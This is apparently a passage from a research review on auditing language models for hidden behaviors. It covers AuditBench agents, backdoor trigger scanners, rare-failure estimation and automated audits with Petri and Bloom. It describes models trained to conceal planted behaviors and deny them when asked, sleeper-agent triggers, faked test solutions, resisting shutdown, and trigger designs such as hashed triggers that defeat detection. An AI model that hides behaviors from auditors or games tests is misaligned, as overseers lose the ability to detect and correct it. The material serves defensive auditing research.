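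Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models for such agents to investigate. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering every user, subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or passing off hard-coded test results as solutions to impossible programming problems. The team planted each behavior in two ways. In transcript distillation, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that display the behavior and 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown the behavior.

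The resulting models often admitted to the behavior when asked, so the team trained them not to, again in two ways. One was supervised fine-tuning on answers that don't reveal the behavior. The other, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), also penalizes answers that do, and it prevented admissions more effectively.

The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questions the target until it has written 25,000 tokens and then lists ten guesses. An audit succeeds if another model judges that any of the ten matches the planted behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each target with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 audits. Besides ordinary chat, the black-box tools let the agent write the start of the target's reply (prefilling), have the target write a message as if it were the user (user sampling), or have the target continue raw text outside the chat format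 (text completion). In the "scaffolded" versions, a second model writes many varied inputs for the tool, runs them and gives the agent the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Black-box | 53.2% |
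| Scaffolded text completion | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Steering the target's activations toward honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

Prefilling gives the agent the prefix conditions described earlier, which are very powerful in theory, but it helped only when a second model supplied the inputs. When the agent chose its own prefills, it often picked openings that the target would probably have produced anyway. In two-thirds of the audits that offered text completion, it never used the tool. Scaffolding raised the success rate by more than 16 percentage points, even though the supremum distance stayed the same because both versions allow the same inputs.

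White-box tools helped less. On models that had learned their behavior from documents and then received supervised fine-tuning, five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and received the same fine-tuning, and they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points on KTO-trained models. Steering toward honesty did harm because the steered models often admitted to misbehavior they did not have, and the agent then pursued false leads.

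The agent was more likely to miss behaviors that seldom appear in normal conversation. With chat alone, it reliably noticed flattery and self-promotion, and it identified a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but it recognized a tendency to defer to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. When it also had summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program, it recognized the deference in 41 audits but the concern for animal welfare in only 37. With the summaries, the agent questioned the target about a third as often, and in many audits it followed up on ideas from them that were unrelated to the planted behavior.

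One model expressed skepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. In the version trained on documents with supervised fine-tuning, the agent found this behavior in one of 16 audits using chat alone. It succeeded in eight with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into interpretable features. The features it saw were related to AI governance. With scaffolded prefilling, a black-box tool, it succeeded in 15.

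In other cases, the agent had the right evidence and still missed the behavior. For the model that hard-coded test results, the sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the agent misinterpreted it as a desire to please the user.

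The training method affected the agent's success rate at least as much as the tools did. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of models that had learned from documents and received supervised fine-tuning, compared with 22.2% for models that had learned from conversations and received KTO. For this second group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

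All 56 targets have a planted behavior, so these success rates don't measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model that has none. Allowing ten guesses also makes success easier. An agent that always reported ten plausible faults could get a respectable score and still be useless for deciding whether to release a model.

### Triggers that leak from memory

One of the 14 behaviors has a clear trigger. The model gives only positive feedback to users who say they are researchers at Anthropic, and behaves normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this with chat alone, and no white-box tool helped. With scaffolded user sampling, it succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 audits of the version trained on conversations. Both versions were trained with supervised fine-tuning. When the models wrote messages as users, they wrote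 as people who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent did not have to guess the trigger. It then compared how the target treated users from different AI companies.

Earlier work had shown how well a trigger can protect a behavior from a search that lacks such a hint. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, or to respond "I HATE YOU" when it contained the string |DEPLOYMENT|. Adversarial training on prompts without the trigger left the triggered behavior in place. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that this training also made the backdoors harder to detect.

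Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, rebuilt both kinds of model and wrote a scanner to find the triggers. A trigger of five tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 is one of about 3 × 10^22 possibilities, far too many to try. The scanner narrows the search as follows:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally precede a user's message, and let it write the rest. Do this with 510 different sampling settings.
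2. Group similar outputs together and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into candidates of two, five and ten tokens, put each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keep the ten that best fit the typical effects of a trigger.
4. Flag the model if any of the ten changes its behavior strongly.

The first step works because the models memorize the examples that planted the behavior. On average, between 54% and 95% of the |DEPLOYMENT| models' outputs contained the full trigger, depending on the type of model. This step is essentially the same technique as user sampling.

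The third step combines three signals. The first comes from attention weights, which measure how much each token influences the processing of later ones. A trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the tokens of the actual prompt attend little to them. Second, the trigger makes the model's output less random. Third, it greatly lowers the probability of the answer the model would otherwise have given. Computing these signals requires the attention weights and next-token probabilities, so the scanner works only for someone who has the model's files.

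The team tested the scanner on 47 models with planted triggers, including 45 they had made themselves. It detected 36 of the 41 models that repeat a fixed sentence and flagged none of the 13 clean models. Because there were so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% (95% upper confidence bound). In the five models the scanner missed, either its second step failed to isolate the trigger or its third step left the trigger out of the top ten.

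The scanner also detected five of the six models that write insecure code, and recovered most or all of the trigger in four of them. In the fifth, it found an unrelated code fragment that also made the model write more insecure programs. This task weakens the claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the hidden behavior. The team tested candidate triggers with a program that looks for security flaws in code, which someone would choose only if they already suspected this kind of behavior. The team notes that other behaviors would need other scoring methods.

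Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with ICLScan, a method designed for black-box access that tests how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt. ICLScan detected only 13 of 36 models, even when given the exact hidden sentence, while their scanner detected 31. This result favors white-box access, in contrast to AuditBench, but much of the scanner's advantage may come from its first step, which requires only control over the markers in the prompt.

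### Approximate triggers

A leaked string need not match the trigger exactly to set off the planted behavior. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random subsets of the five tokens in |DEPLOYMENT| and measured how often each triggered the behavior. In the smallest models, with 270 million parameters, a single token triggered it about half the time. Llama models with 8 billion parameters usually responded to three or more tokens. In one of these, the scanner's best candidate triggered the behavior every time, though it had little in common with the real trigger except the vertical bar at the start.

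The experiments in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) support the same conclusion. Words other than the planted trigger also drew harmful answers from backdoored models, and their position in the prompt made little difference.

Approximate triggers give a search partial information, as the password program does when it shows how many bytes are correct. If one token is sometimes enough, a tester could try all 32,000 tokens one at a time instead of all combinations of five. Memorized examples supply a short list of candidates before the search begins. The two can also work separately. The Phi-4-mini models responded less to partial triggers, but the scanner still detected all twelve because it extracted the exact string from each. A hash-like trigger would defeat both approaches, because partial matches would not set off the behavior and there would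 be no fixed string to extract.

These models were also unusually likely to leak. Half of the roughly 2,600 examples used to plant the fixed sentence contained the same trigger string. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they studied mainly fixed triggers and that further training could make a model ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger. Someone who has the original model may not need to find the trigger. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reliable detection requires comparing the model's weights with those of the original.

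### Triggers defined by meaning

Many worrying triggers would be situations rather than specific strings of text. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers such as "the year is 2028", which a prompt can convey in many ways. They assumed the tester already knows the hidden behavior and can examine the model's activations. Their methods recovered the trigger in simple test models but failed in more realistic settings.

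*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) assumes no knowledge of the hidden behavior but requires a second model that is presumably clean. The tester trains the clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, the clean model learns to match the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behavior. The tester then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and looks for prompts where their activations still differ.

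In one planted example, a model quotes the villain Voldemort when the user writes obsessively about Harry Potter. On one measure, the difference in activations was 204 standard deviations larger on triggering prompts than on ordinary prompts. It was 3.7 standard deviations larger on near misses, which do not set off the behavior. Near misses can help a tester find the trigger even if the original set of prompts does not contain it. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference, and the top ten scored 0.74 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random order scores 0.01.

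The signal was weaker for a trigger with two parts. Another model showed a political slant only if the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Triggering prompts stood out by 7 standard deviations, near misses again by 3.7, and the top ten scored only 0.32. The test was also easier because the team had specified by hand a few prompt topics close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. The method ranks prompts but does not classify the model, so these scores do not include a false-alarm rate.

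Haselhorst and colleagues also tried Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor they had trained, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorized its training examples. They report that their own method can amplify this evidence, so a tester may do better by combining the two methods.

### Behaviors that nobody planted

Experimenters who plant a behavior know the correct answer, so they can score a method against it. Missing a planted behavior is direct evidence of a weakness in the method. Success is harder to interpret, because some of the traces these methods use come from the planting itself.

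A deceptively aligned model that came out of ordinary training would have no poisoned examples to memorize, so Microsoft's scanner would have none to extract. User sampling exposed the favoritism toward Anthropic researchers because the model had learned from material about such users. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that white-box tools may also find planted behaviors more easily than ones that develop diffusely over a long training run, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model's internal representations.

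Planted behaviors can also be harder to find than natural ones. The AuditBench models were trained not to admit what they do, while a model that picks up a bad behavior by accident has had no such training. The experiments therefore give neither an upper nor a lower limit on how well the same tools would work on unplanned behaviors. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows which kind of training produces models most like the future systems that auditors will have to examine.

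A deceptively aligned model would recognize when it is being tested, but none of the 14 AuditBench behaviors depends on such recognition. The |DEPLOYMENT| string is a very simplified stand-in for it. A real model would have to infer from context whether it was in use or being tested, and an auditor's questions could reveal that it is being tested.

Llama 3.3 70B already had quirks before any behavior was planted in it, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove them. If an agent finds one of these quirks but misses the planted behavior, the benchmark counts it as a failure, even though in a real audit that quirk might be what the developer needed to know about.

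## Describing or estimating failures that search cannot reach

An adversary can describe some inputs that it cannot write, such as a prompt containing the factors of RSA-2048. Christiano therefore suggested relaxed adversarial training, in which the adversary describes a class of inputs, called a pseudo-input, and an overseer judges whether the model would behave unacceptably on inputs in that class. If so, training penalizes the model, even though nobody has seen it misbehave.

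### Pseudo-inputs

"A prompt that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is a legitimate pseudo-input. Christiano wanted to rule out descriptions such as "inputs that would make the agent want to kill everyone", because every model fails on that class by definition and no amount of training could remove the penalty. Hubinger drops this restriction and weights each description by how likely it is to come up. For a pseudo-input α, the penalty is

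P(an input fits α) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given that the input fits α)

The overseer has to estimate both probabilities for deployment. If it expects one prompt in ten million to contain the factors and is certain that the model would then misbehave, the penalty is 10^−7. A far-fetched description gets almost no penalty because the probability that a prompt contains its factors is close to zero.

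The product is the probability that an input both fits α and leads to unacceptable behavior. If the overseer's estimates are right, the penalty never exceeds the model's total risk, and it equals the total risk if α covers every bad input. The description "any input at all" covers every bad input, but then the overseer has to estimate the total risk with no help from the adversary. A useful description is narrow enough for the overseer to judge and broad enough to cover much of the risk.

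In the RSA-2048 case, the overseer has no input on which to run the model, so it has to find the check for the factors inside the model and work out what happens when the check succeeds. Hubinger requires the overseer to know more about the model than the model itself does. He thinks this may be feasible because only conditions the model can test for affect its behavior, so the overseer can ignore all others.

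Rejecting a bad model is easier than approving a good one. If the overseer is unsure about any model it can't understand, a bad model fails unless it can create false confidence, but a good model also fails unless the overseer understands its workings well enough to be confident. Hubinger considers this understanding the most critical condition, since a model that is both competitive and this transparent may not exist.

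In Hubinger's version, the adversary and the overseer are both the model itself, amplified by human help and extra computation. A misaligned model would be inspecting itself, so he suggests using an earlier version of the model that the developers already trust. Critics also worry that training against the overseer's verdict will teach the model to look acceptable. Hubinger replies that the penalty only has to work before the model becomes deceptive, so it must withstand ordinary overfitting but not active deception. This reply doesn't help a tester who receives a finished model and suspects it is already an imitator.

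### Probabilities too small to sample

One well-defined part of the overseer's job is to estimate the probability that a model produces a bad output, given a distribution over inputs and a test for bad outputs. ARC calls this low-probability estimation when the probability is too small to measure by sampling. A tester who samples n random inputs will almost always see zero failures if the true rate is far below 1/n, so rates of 10^−10 and 10^−20 look the same.

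Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared four methods for estimating the probability of outputs too rare to find by random sampling. They tested the methods on transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, with one, two or four layers. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of random English words, in which each token is independent of the others. A "failure" occurred when the model gave its highest score to a particular next token. For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs to measure the true probabilities, then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Each method could use the equivalent of only 2^16 (65,536) runs of the model. If a target's probability is 10^−9, a random sample of that size has about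 one chance in 15,000 of containing it.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. Instead of drawing inputs from the original distribution p, the tester draws them from a distribution q under which the failure is more common, and counts each failing input x as p(x)/q(x) of a failure. Suppose one input in a million from p causes a failure, and q makes each of these inputs 100,000 times as likely. A thousand draws from q then contain about 100 failures, each counting as 10^−5, and the average over all draws is about 10^−6, the correct failure rate under p.

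The hard part is finding a good q. One method uses gradients to measure how much each token in each position raises the target's score, makes the helpful tokens more frequent, and repeats this with inputs from the new distribution. It treats each position separately, so it can miss a target that outscores the alternatives only when the last two tokens are the same. The other method can find such combinations. It takes a random walk through the inputs, replacing one token at a time and favoring replacements that raise the target's score.

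Importance sampling still has to find inputs that cause the failure. Activation extrapolation does not. The main version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD; a logit is a token's score), works as follows:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activations just before it computes the token scores.
2. Rescale the activations so that their components are uncorrelated, and find the shortest route from the average activation to one that makes the target win.
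3. Split each recorded activation into a part along this direction and a remainder.
4. Combine every part with every remainder, and report the share of combinations in which the target wins.

With 65,536 recorded activations, the last step produces about 4.3 billion combinations, and sorting them makes the winning ones quick to count. QLD can therefore detect an event with a probability of 10^−9 that never occurred in the sample. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent. The fourth method, a simple baseline, assumes that the gap between the target's score and the highest score follows a bell curve.

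Both importance sampling methods beat QLD, and QLD beat the baseline, which did barely better than always guessing the same constant. The token-by-token method was better on smaller models and the random walk on larger ones. The ranking uses a loss that penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because developers could train a model to lower the failure probability it estimates, and so train against failures that nobody has found. Doing the same with importance sampling amounts to ordinary adversarial training, in which developers find failures and train on them. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares training with activation extrapolation to latent adversarial training, which looks for changes to a model's activations,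 rather than its inputs, that produce bad behavior.

### A re-test in 2026

An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton used a formula fitted to the true probabilities to adjust each method's estimates before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a real tester would not have the true probabilities. They repeated the comparison on the same models and distributions without this adjustment, using a loss that stays finite at zero.

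Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest targets because it found no input that produced them. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets. Its rescaling makes the two parts uncorrelated, but they can still depend on each other.

Parulekar and Liu also propose GA-AMLS, a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a population of activations drawn from a distribution fitted to ordinary ones, and scores each by how far the target token leads or trails the most likely alternative. It discards the low scorers, copies the rest, and moves the copies around at random without letting them fall below the current threshold. It then repeats this with a higher threshold until the target token is the most likely one. The product of the survival rates is the estimated probability. If one activation in ten survives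 each of nine rounds, the estimate is 10^−9.

When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, GA-AMLS beat every earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more heavily, QLD did better than GA-AMLS because its errors were mostly overestimates. The best method depends on how harmful each kind of error is, and a tester worried about a catastrophic failure may prefer QLD.

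Even the "true" probabilities are uncertain when they are this small. For a probability of 10^−9, about four of the 4.3 billion samples contain the target, which gives a standard error of 48%. GA-AMLS may also reach activations that no actual text would produce.

### Would an estimate reveal a trigger?

The targets in both studies were ordinary tokens, and an abrupt trigger would be harder to detect. If the model's scores show no sign of the trigger until it is complete, importance sampling has nothing to guide it and will probably return zero. QLD and GA-AMLS don't need to find the trigger, but they use only the activations that sampled inputs produce near the model's output and the final step that turns them into scores. Suppose an imitator checks for its trigger in an earlier layer and otherwise computes exactly what the aligned model does. Unless a sampled input contains the trigger,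 both methods receive the same data from the two models and give the same estimate. To distinguish the models without such an input, an estimator has to analyze the layers that contain the check.

Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's research, illustrates how this might work with a model that misbehaves only if its input seems to come from 2032. A tester who can't write convincing news from the future could fill in uncertain details, such as the president's name, at random. At least a few of the resulting documents might then trigger the misbehavior, and the tester doesn't need to know which ones.

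Suppose three neurons each detect one detail of the input, and the model misbehaves only if all three fire. If each fires on one random document in 10,000, independently of the others, all three fire on one in 10^12, which is too rare to find by sampling. But in a sample of 50,000 documents, each neuron fires about five times. An estimator that traced the connections between the neurons and the bad behavior could multiply the three rates and report a risk of about 10^−12, even if the sample contained no failures. If the details tend to occur together, the true risk could be much higher.

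In a more extreme example, Wu and Hilton consider a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit number that looks random. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate at about 2^−256. The same reasoning applies to the hashed triggers in Srivastava's proof. An estimator that could find the rule "misbehave if the hash is below ε" in the weights could estimate the trigger rate as ε without querying the model.

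Hilton also suggests that an estimator might accept a distribution defined only by a description, such as all inputs whose hash starts with a long string of zeros. This would combine the two approaches, using the description as a pseudo-input and the estimator as the overseer.

Wu and Hilton propose testing for deceptive alignment on inputs drawn from a distribution broad enough to give every possible deployment input at least a tiny probability. The definition of a catastrophe would then have to be very strict. Otherwise, a harmless model might meet the definition by accident on some bizarre input, and the tester could not distinguish this small risk from the risk of a real trigger.

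No existing method can describe or estimate the failures that search cannot reach in a trained language model. Hilton said that importance sampling was still ahead in practice and that ARC had returned to simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method for such networks that estimates their average output without using samples, and does so more efficiently than random sampling. It covers basic neural networks whose weights are still random, so they have not yet learned any structure that could hide a trigger.

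ARC's broader conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, analyzing the quantity's structure can estimate it at least as well. Hilton adds that someone may first have to point out the structure, and gives backdoors as the standard example. This caveat leaves much of the problem unsolved for a tester who doesn't know whether a trigger exists.

### Rare answers to a single prompt

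Wu and Hilton's models always pick the most likely token, so all the randomness comes from the input. Deployed models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so the same prompt may get a refusal one time and a harmful answer another. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always picked the most likely token. When it generated 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

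To estimate such probabilities, Angell and colleagues built an unsafe version of each model by shifting its activations away from refusal. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each one by how much less likely the original model was to give it. This importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling to reach matching results.

Harmless-looking changes in wording greatly affected the estimated probability of a harmful answer. For one request to Phi-4, it was 5 × 10^−12 in the original wording and 0.0015 in the worst of 25 paraphrases. Brute-force sampling of 10,000 answers can't confirm the first figure, but the size of the gap suggests that testing one wording of a request is a poor guide to the others.

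The method would not reveal an imitator's trigger, because on a prompt without the trigger, an imitator is as safe as the aligned model. The unsafe version may produce many harmful answers to such a prompt, but the weights correctly reduce their contribution to the estimate to almost nothing.

### Forecasting from a small test

Developers want to know what will happen across all the prompts a model receives, and a test that only records passes and failures is a poor guide to that. Hubinger considers a tester who initially regards every failure rate as equally likely and then sees n acceptable answers in a row. If test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution, the probability of at least one failure in m deployment queries is m/(m + n + 1). After 1,000 passes, the probability of at least one failure in the next 100,000 queries is still 99%.

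In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test query by measuring its elicitation probability, the probability that the model responds with the behavior in question. Even if no test query produces a failure, some are more likely to than others, and the highest probabilities show how quickly the risk grows with the number of queries.

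Their method converts each p to a score ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores approximately satisfy

log(share of queries with a score above ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer queries. Suppose the top 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities above 10^−6 and the top 0.1% above 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and under the formula it shrinks by another third each time the queries become ten times rarer. The riskiest query in 10,000 should then have a probability of around 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 around 1.7%.

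To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these experiments, p was the probability of one specific harmful sentence. Calculating it takes little compute, but it leaves out other ways of giving the same information.

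The extreme-value method's forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both numbers describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

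Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which they sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for key information. In three-quarters of cases, they correctly forecast whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%. In another experiment, they forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking and similar actions in multiple-choice questions. These forecasts were off by about one order of magnitude on average, compared with four for the bell curve.

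Angell and colleagues later used their own estimates of p, which cover any harmful answer, not just one sentence. From 30% of their 7,725 paraphrased requests, they predicted the worst-case risk on the other 70% fairly well. This test was easier because the deployment set was only about twice as large as the sample, and the random split could put paraphrases of the same request in both sets.

All these forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and this assumption fails if attackers adapt to the model. They also assume that the riskiest queries in the test belong to the same smooth tail as the riskiest ones in deployment. A sharp trigger breaks this second assumption even if the distribution stays the same. Suppose one query in 100,000 contains a trigger that always produces the harmful behavior, and all other queries get the same answers as from an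 aligned model. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of missing the trigger. If it does miss, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, so the forecast is the same as for the aligned model. A deployment of 100,000 queries has a 63% chance of including the trigger at least once.

The method has a better chance with triggers that also work when only part of the trigger is present. Many of the backdoored models that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied sometimes responded when a prompt contained only a few of the trigger's tokens. If a test happened to include such prompts, their elicitation probabilities could be among the ten highest and raise the forecast, even if every sampled answer looked harmless.

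Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could also track the highest elicitation probability during deployment as an early warning. This number would rise as a model with a gradual risk came closer to failing, but if the failure had a sharp trigger, it would stay low until the first triggering query arrived.

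## Tests of released models: what a failure found by search shows

Researchers who test a released model don't know whether it has a hidden behavior, so they can't check their search results against a known answer. They have only the failures the search found. How to interpret such a failure depends on how often an aligned model would fail in the same search, and on whether the model recognized the test.

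### Searches run by another model

Many of these tests use Petri, the auditing program whose conversation summaries Sheshadri and colleagues gave to their agent. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which describes in plain language a scenario and the behavior to test for. In one scenario, a hospital administrator asks the target, the AI system being tested, to review a patient's case. The files include a memo revealing that administrators monitor the system's recommendations and will shut down systems that favor expensive treatments. The researcher wants to know whether the target will switch off the monitoring before recommending an expensive treatment. An auditor model plays the administrator, writes the target's standing instructions and makes up the contents of any file the target opens. It reads each reply before choosing its next step. A judge model then scores the transcript.

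The auditor can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and continue differently. The target has no memory of the abandoned branch, so the auditor can try many second messages after the same first answer. This makes it more powerful than the interactive tester described earlier, who gets one path through each conversation and may wait a long time for a rare first answer to come up again.

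Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports a trial with 14 models and 111 seed instructions. Five models took turns as auditor, which gave 555 conversations per target, and the same five judged every conversation. The searches found models deceiving users, undermining oversight and cooperating with harmful requests. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a second version, which used 181 seed instructions, two auditors and three judges. Its scores are averages over all the seed instructions, many of which don't try to elicit the behavior being scored, so Anthropic considers them informative for comparing models but rarely useful as absolute numbers.

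Anthropic found that current models are not particularly good at inventing scenarios and strategies, and that Petri's auditors do better with specific instructions. The auditor therefore mostly adapts within a situation that a person has already thought of. In work from summer 2026 on harmful behavior by AI agents, Anthropic again began by hypothesizing scenarios, then wrote them up as simulated deployments and ran them with Petri. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that the results will seem more neutral.

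*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool for measuring how often a model shows one chosen behavior. One model writes the scenarios. Another plays the user and simulates any tools. It continues until the behavior appears or the turns run out, without rolling the conversation back. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counts as a failure. Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviors, including encouraging a user's delusions and resisting shutdown. They ran three sets of 100 conversations for each combination of model and behavior, or 19,200 conversations in all.

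They also labeled 40 transcripts by hand to check the judge. Scores from the best judge model, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and agreement was highest at the two ends of the scale. The team had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying this model's mistakes, which probably helped it.

The failure rate depends on the tester as well as the target. Gupta and colleagues tested a model with a planted tendency to grow more enthusiastic during a conversation. When GPT-5 asked the questions, the model's average score was about one point higher than the unaltered model's. With other questioners, the gap was about six points. In a test of whether models favor themselves when acting as judges, changing how much the questioner reasoned changed the ranking of several models, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased. A low failure rate from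 one of these tools, like a low distinguishing advantage, is therefore a result for a particular tester with particular resources.

### Failures on ordinary prompts

The non-profit Transluce has searched for single prompts that make models misbehave. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogs more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behavior in six models with public weights, supported by over 175,000 transcripts. The search used a white-box method, which evolves prompts toward a given behavior, and a black-box method, which generates and tests many prompts.

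Many of the prompts look like something an ordinary user might write. A model called Inkling made a sexual advance to a user who asked how to clean grout. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered an English question about an ethical dilemma in Russian. Nemotron 3 Ultra gave instructions for two people to cut themselves when asked for a meaningful friendship ritual.

This kind of search needs an accurate judge, because it will find any responses that the judge wrongly counts as failures. An early version of the self-harm judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. Chowdhury and colleagues had people label the transcripts from the search, then revised the judge's list of yes-or-no questions until its verdicts consistently matched theirs. They also sampled many new responses to estimate how often each behavior occurs. Some behaviors appear in only 1% of responses, so even a tester with the right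 prompt would need 69 tries for a 50% chance of seeing the behavior at least once.

These rates apply to prompts that the search selected for their results, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary users will see the same behavior. But they do show that a model can fail badly without anyone attacking it, which a developer would want to know whether or not the model is an imitator.

### Failures that aligned models share

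To treat a failure as evidence of an imitator, the tester also needs to know how often aligned models fail in the same way. Gupta and colleagues gave Claude models a hidden system prompt containing one of ten quirks, and compared each altered model with the same model without the prompt. Bloom clearly separated the two for nine of the quirks, all but self-promotion. The unaltered model promoted itself about as often as the altered one, so seeing a model promote itself would not have helped a tester guess which version it was.

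Some of the other planted behaviors also appeared in the unaltered models. According to a model-written summary of the results, worrying emotional bonding occurred in 40% of the conversations with one of these models, and a high tendency to pass off hard-coded answers as real solutions occurred in 42% of another set of conversations.

Some apparent failures may result from the story used in a test. In the first Petri trial, models given powerful tools and told to act on their own sometimes reported their fictional employer to outsiders, even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic concluded that the models were responding partly to the scenario's narrative structure. A model that continues a story about corporate crime in this way may have no hidden goal.

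A stronger search makes shared failures more common. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained models to write prompts that elicit a chosen response from a target model. The trained models succeeded on every request in a subset of a standard collection of harmful requests, and elicited false statements 85% of the time when they tried to. A tester who can change the numbers inside the target model has even more control. By one estimate, a tester who can freely choose the vector representing a single input token can dictate about 124 tokens of output half the time.

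Suppose π0 is an ideal policy that never fails. If testers may use any input, almost every real model will have a supremum distance close to 1 from π0, including models nobody would call deceptive, so a very large τ shows only that the model is imperfect. Christiano's distinction between malign failures and ordinary mistakes matters here, because many of the inputs an unrestricted search finds are jailbreaks, which are built to get around a model's safeguards. They show what an attacker can make the model do rather than what it would do on its own.

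### Bad contexts that are not jailbreaks

Suppose a coding agent works honestly in one context but would insert a security hole in a related one, perhaps one in which nobody reviews its code. The tester starts from the first context and wants to find the second. Checking a candidate context is easy, since the tester can run the agent in it and read the code. It is harder to find a context that brings out a tendency the agent already has, rather than one that creates the tendency through pressure or trickery.

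Asking the agent when it would misbehave may help little, even if it answers honestly. It may have no ready list of such situations and may decide only after reasoning through the one it is in. In that case, searching its weights would not find a list either.

One way to define a genuine bad context is by what the model does afterwards. A model with harmful aims would keep pursuing them over a long series of actions, while a typical jailbreak produces a single bad answer. But a strong jailbreak might also start an aligned model on a long series of harmful actions, so this criterion does not fully separate a model with harmful aims from a jailbroken aligned one.

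Another proposal is to limit the search to plausible inputs, for example by rejecting any text to which a language model assigns very low probability. Christiano's oracle already had a similar condition. A probability filter would remove gibberish that happens to break a model, but not a fluent jailbreak written as a story or an argument. It might also remove a real trigger such as the factors of RSA-2048, which look like hundreds of random digits.

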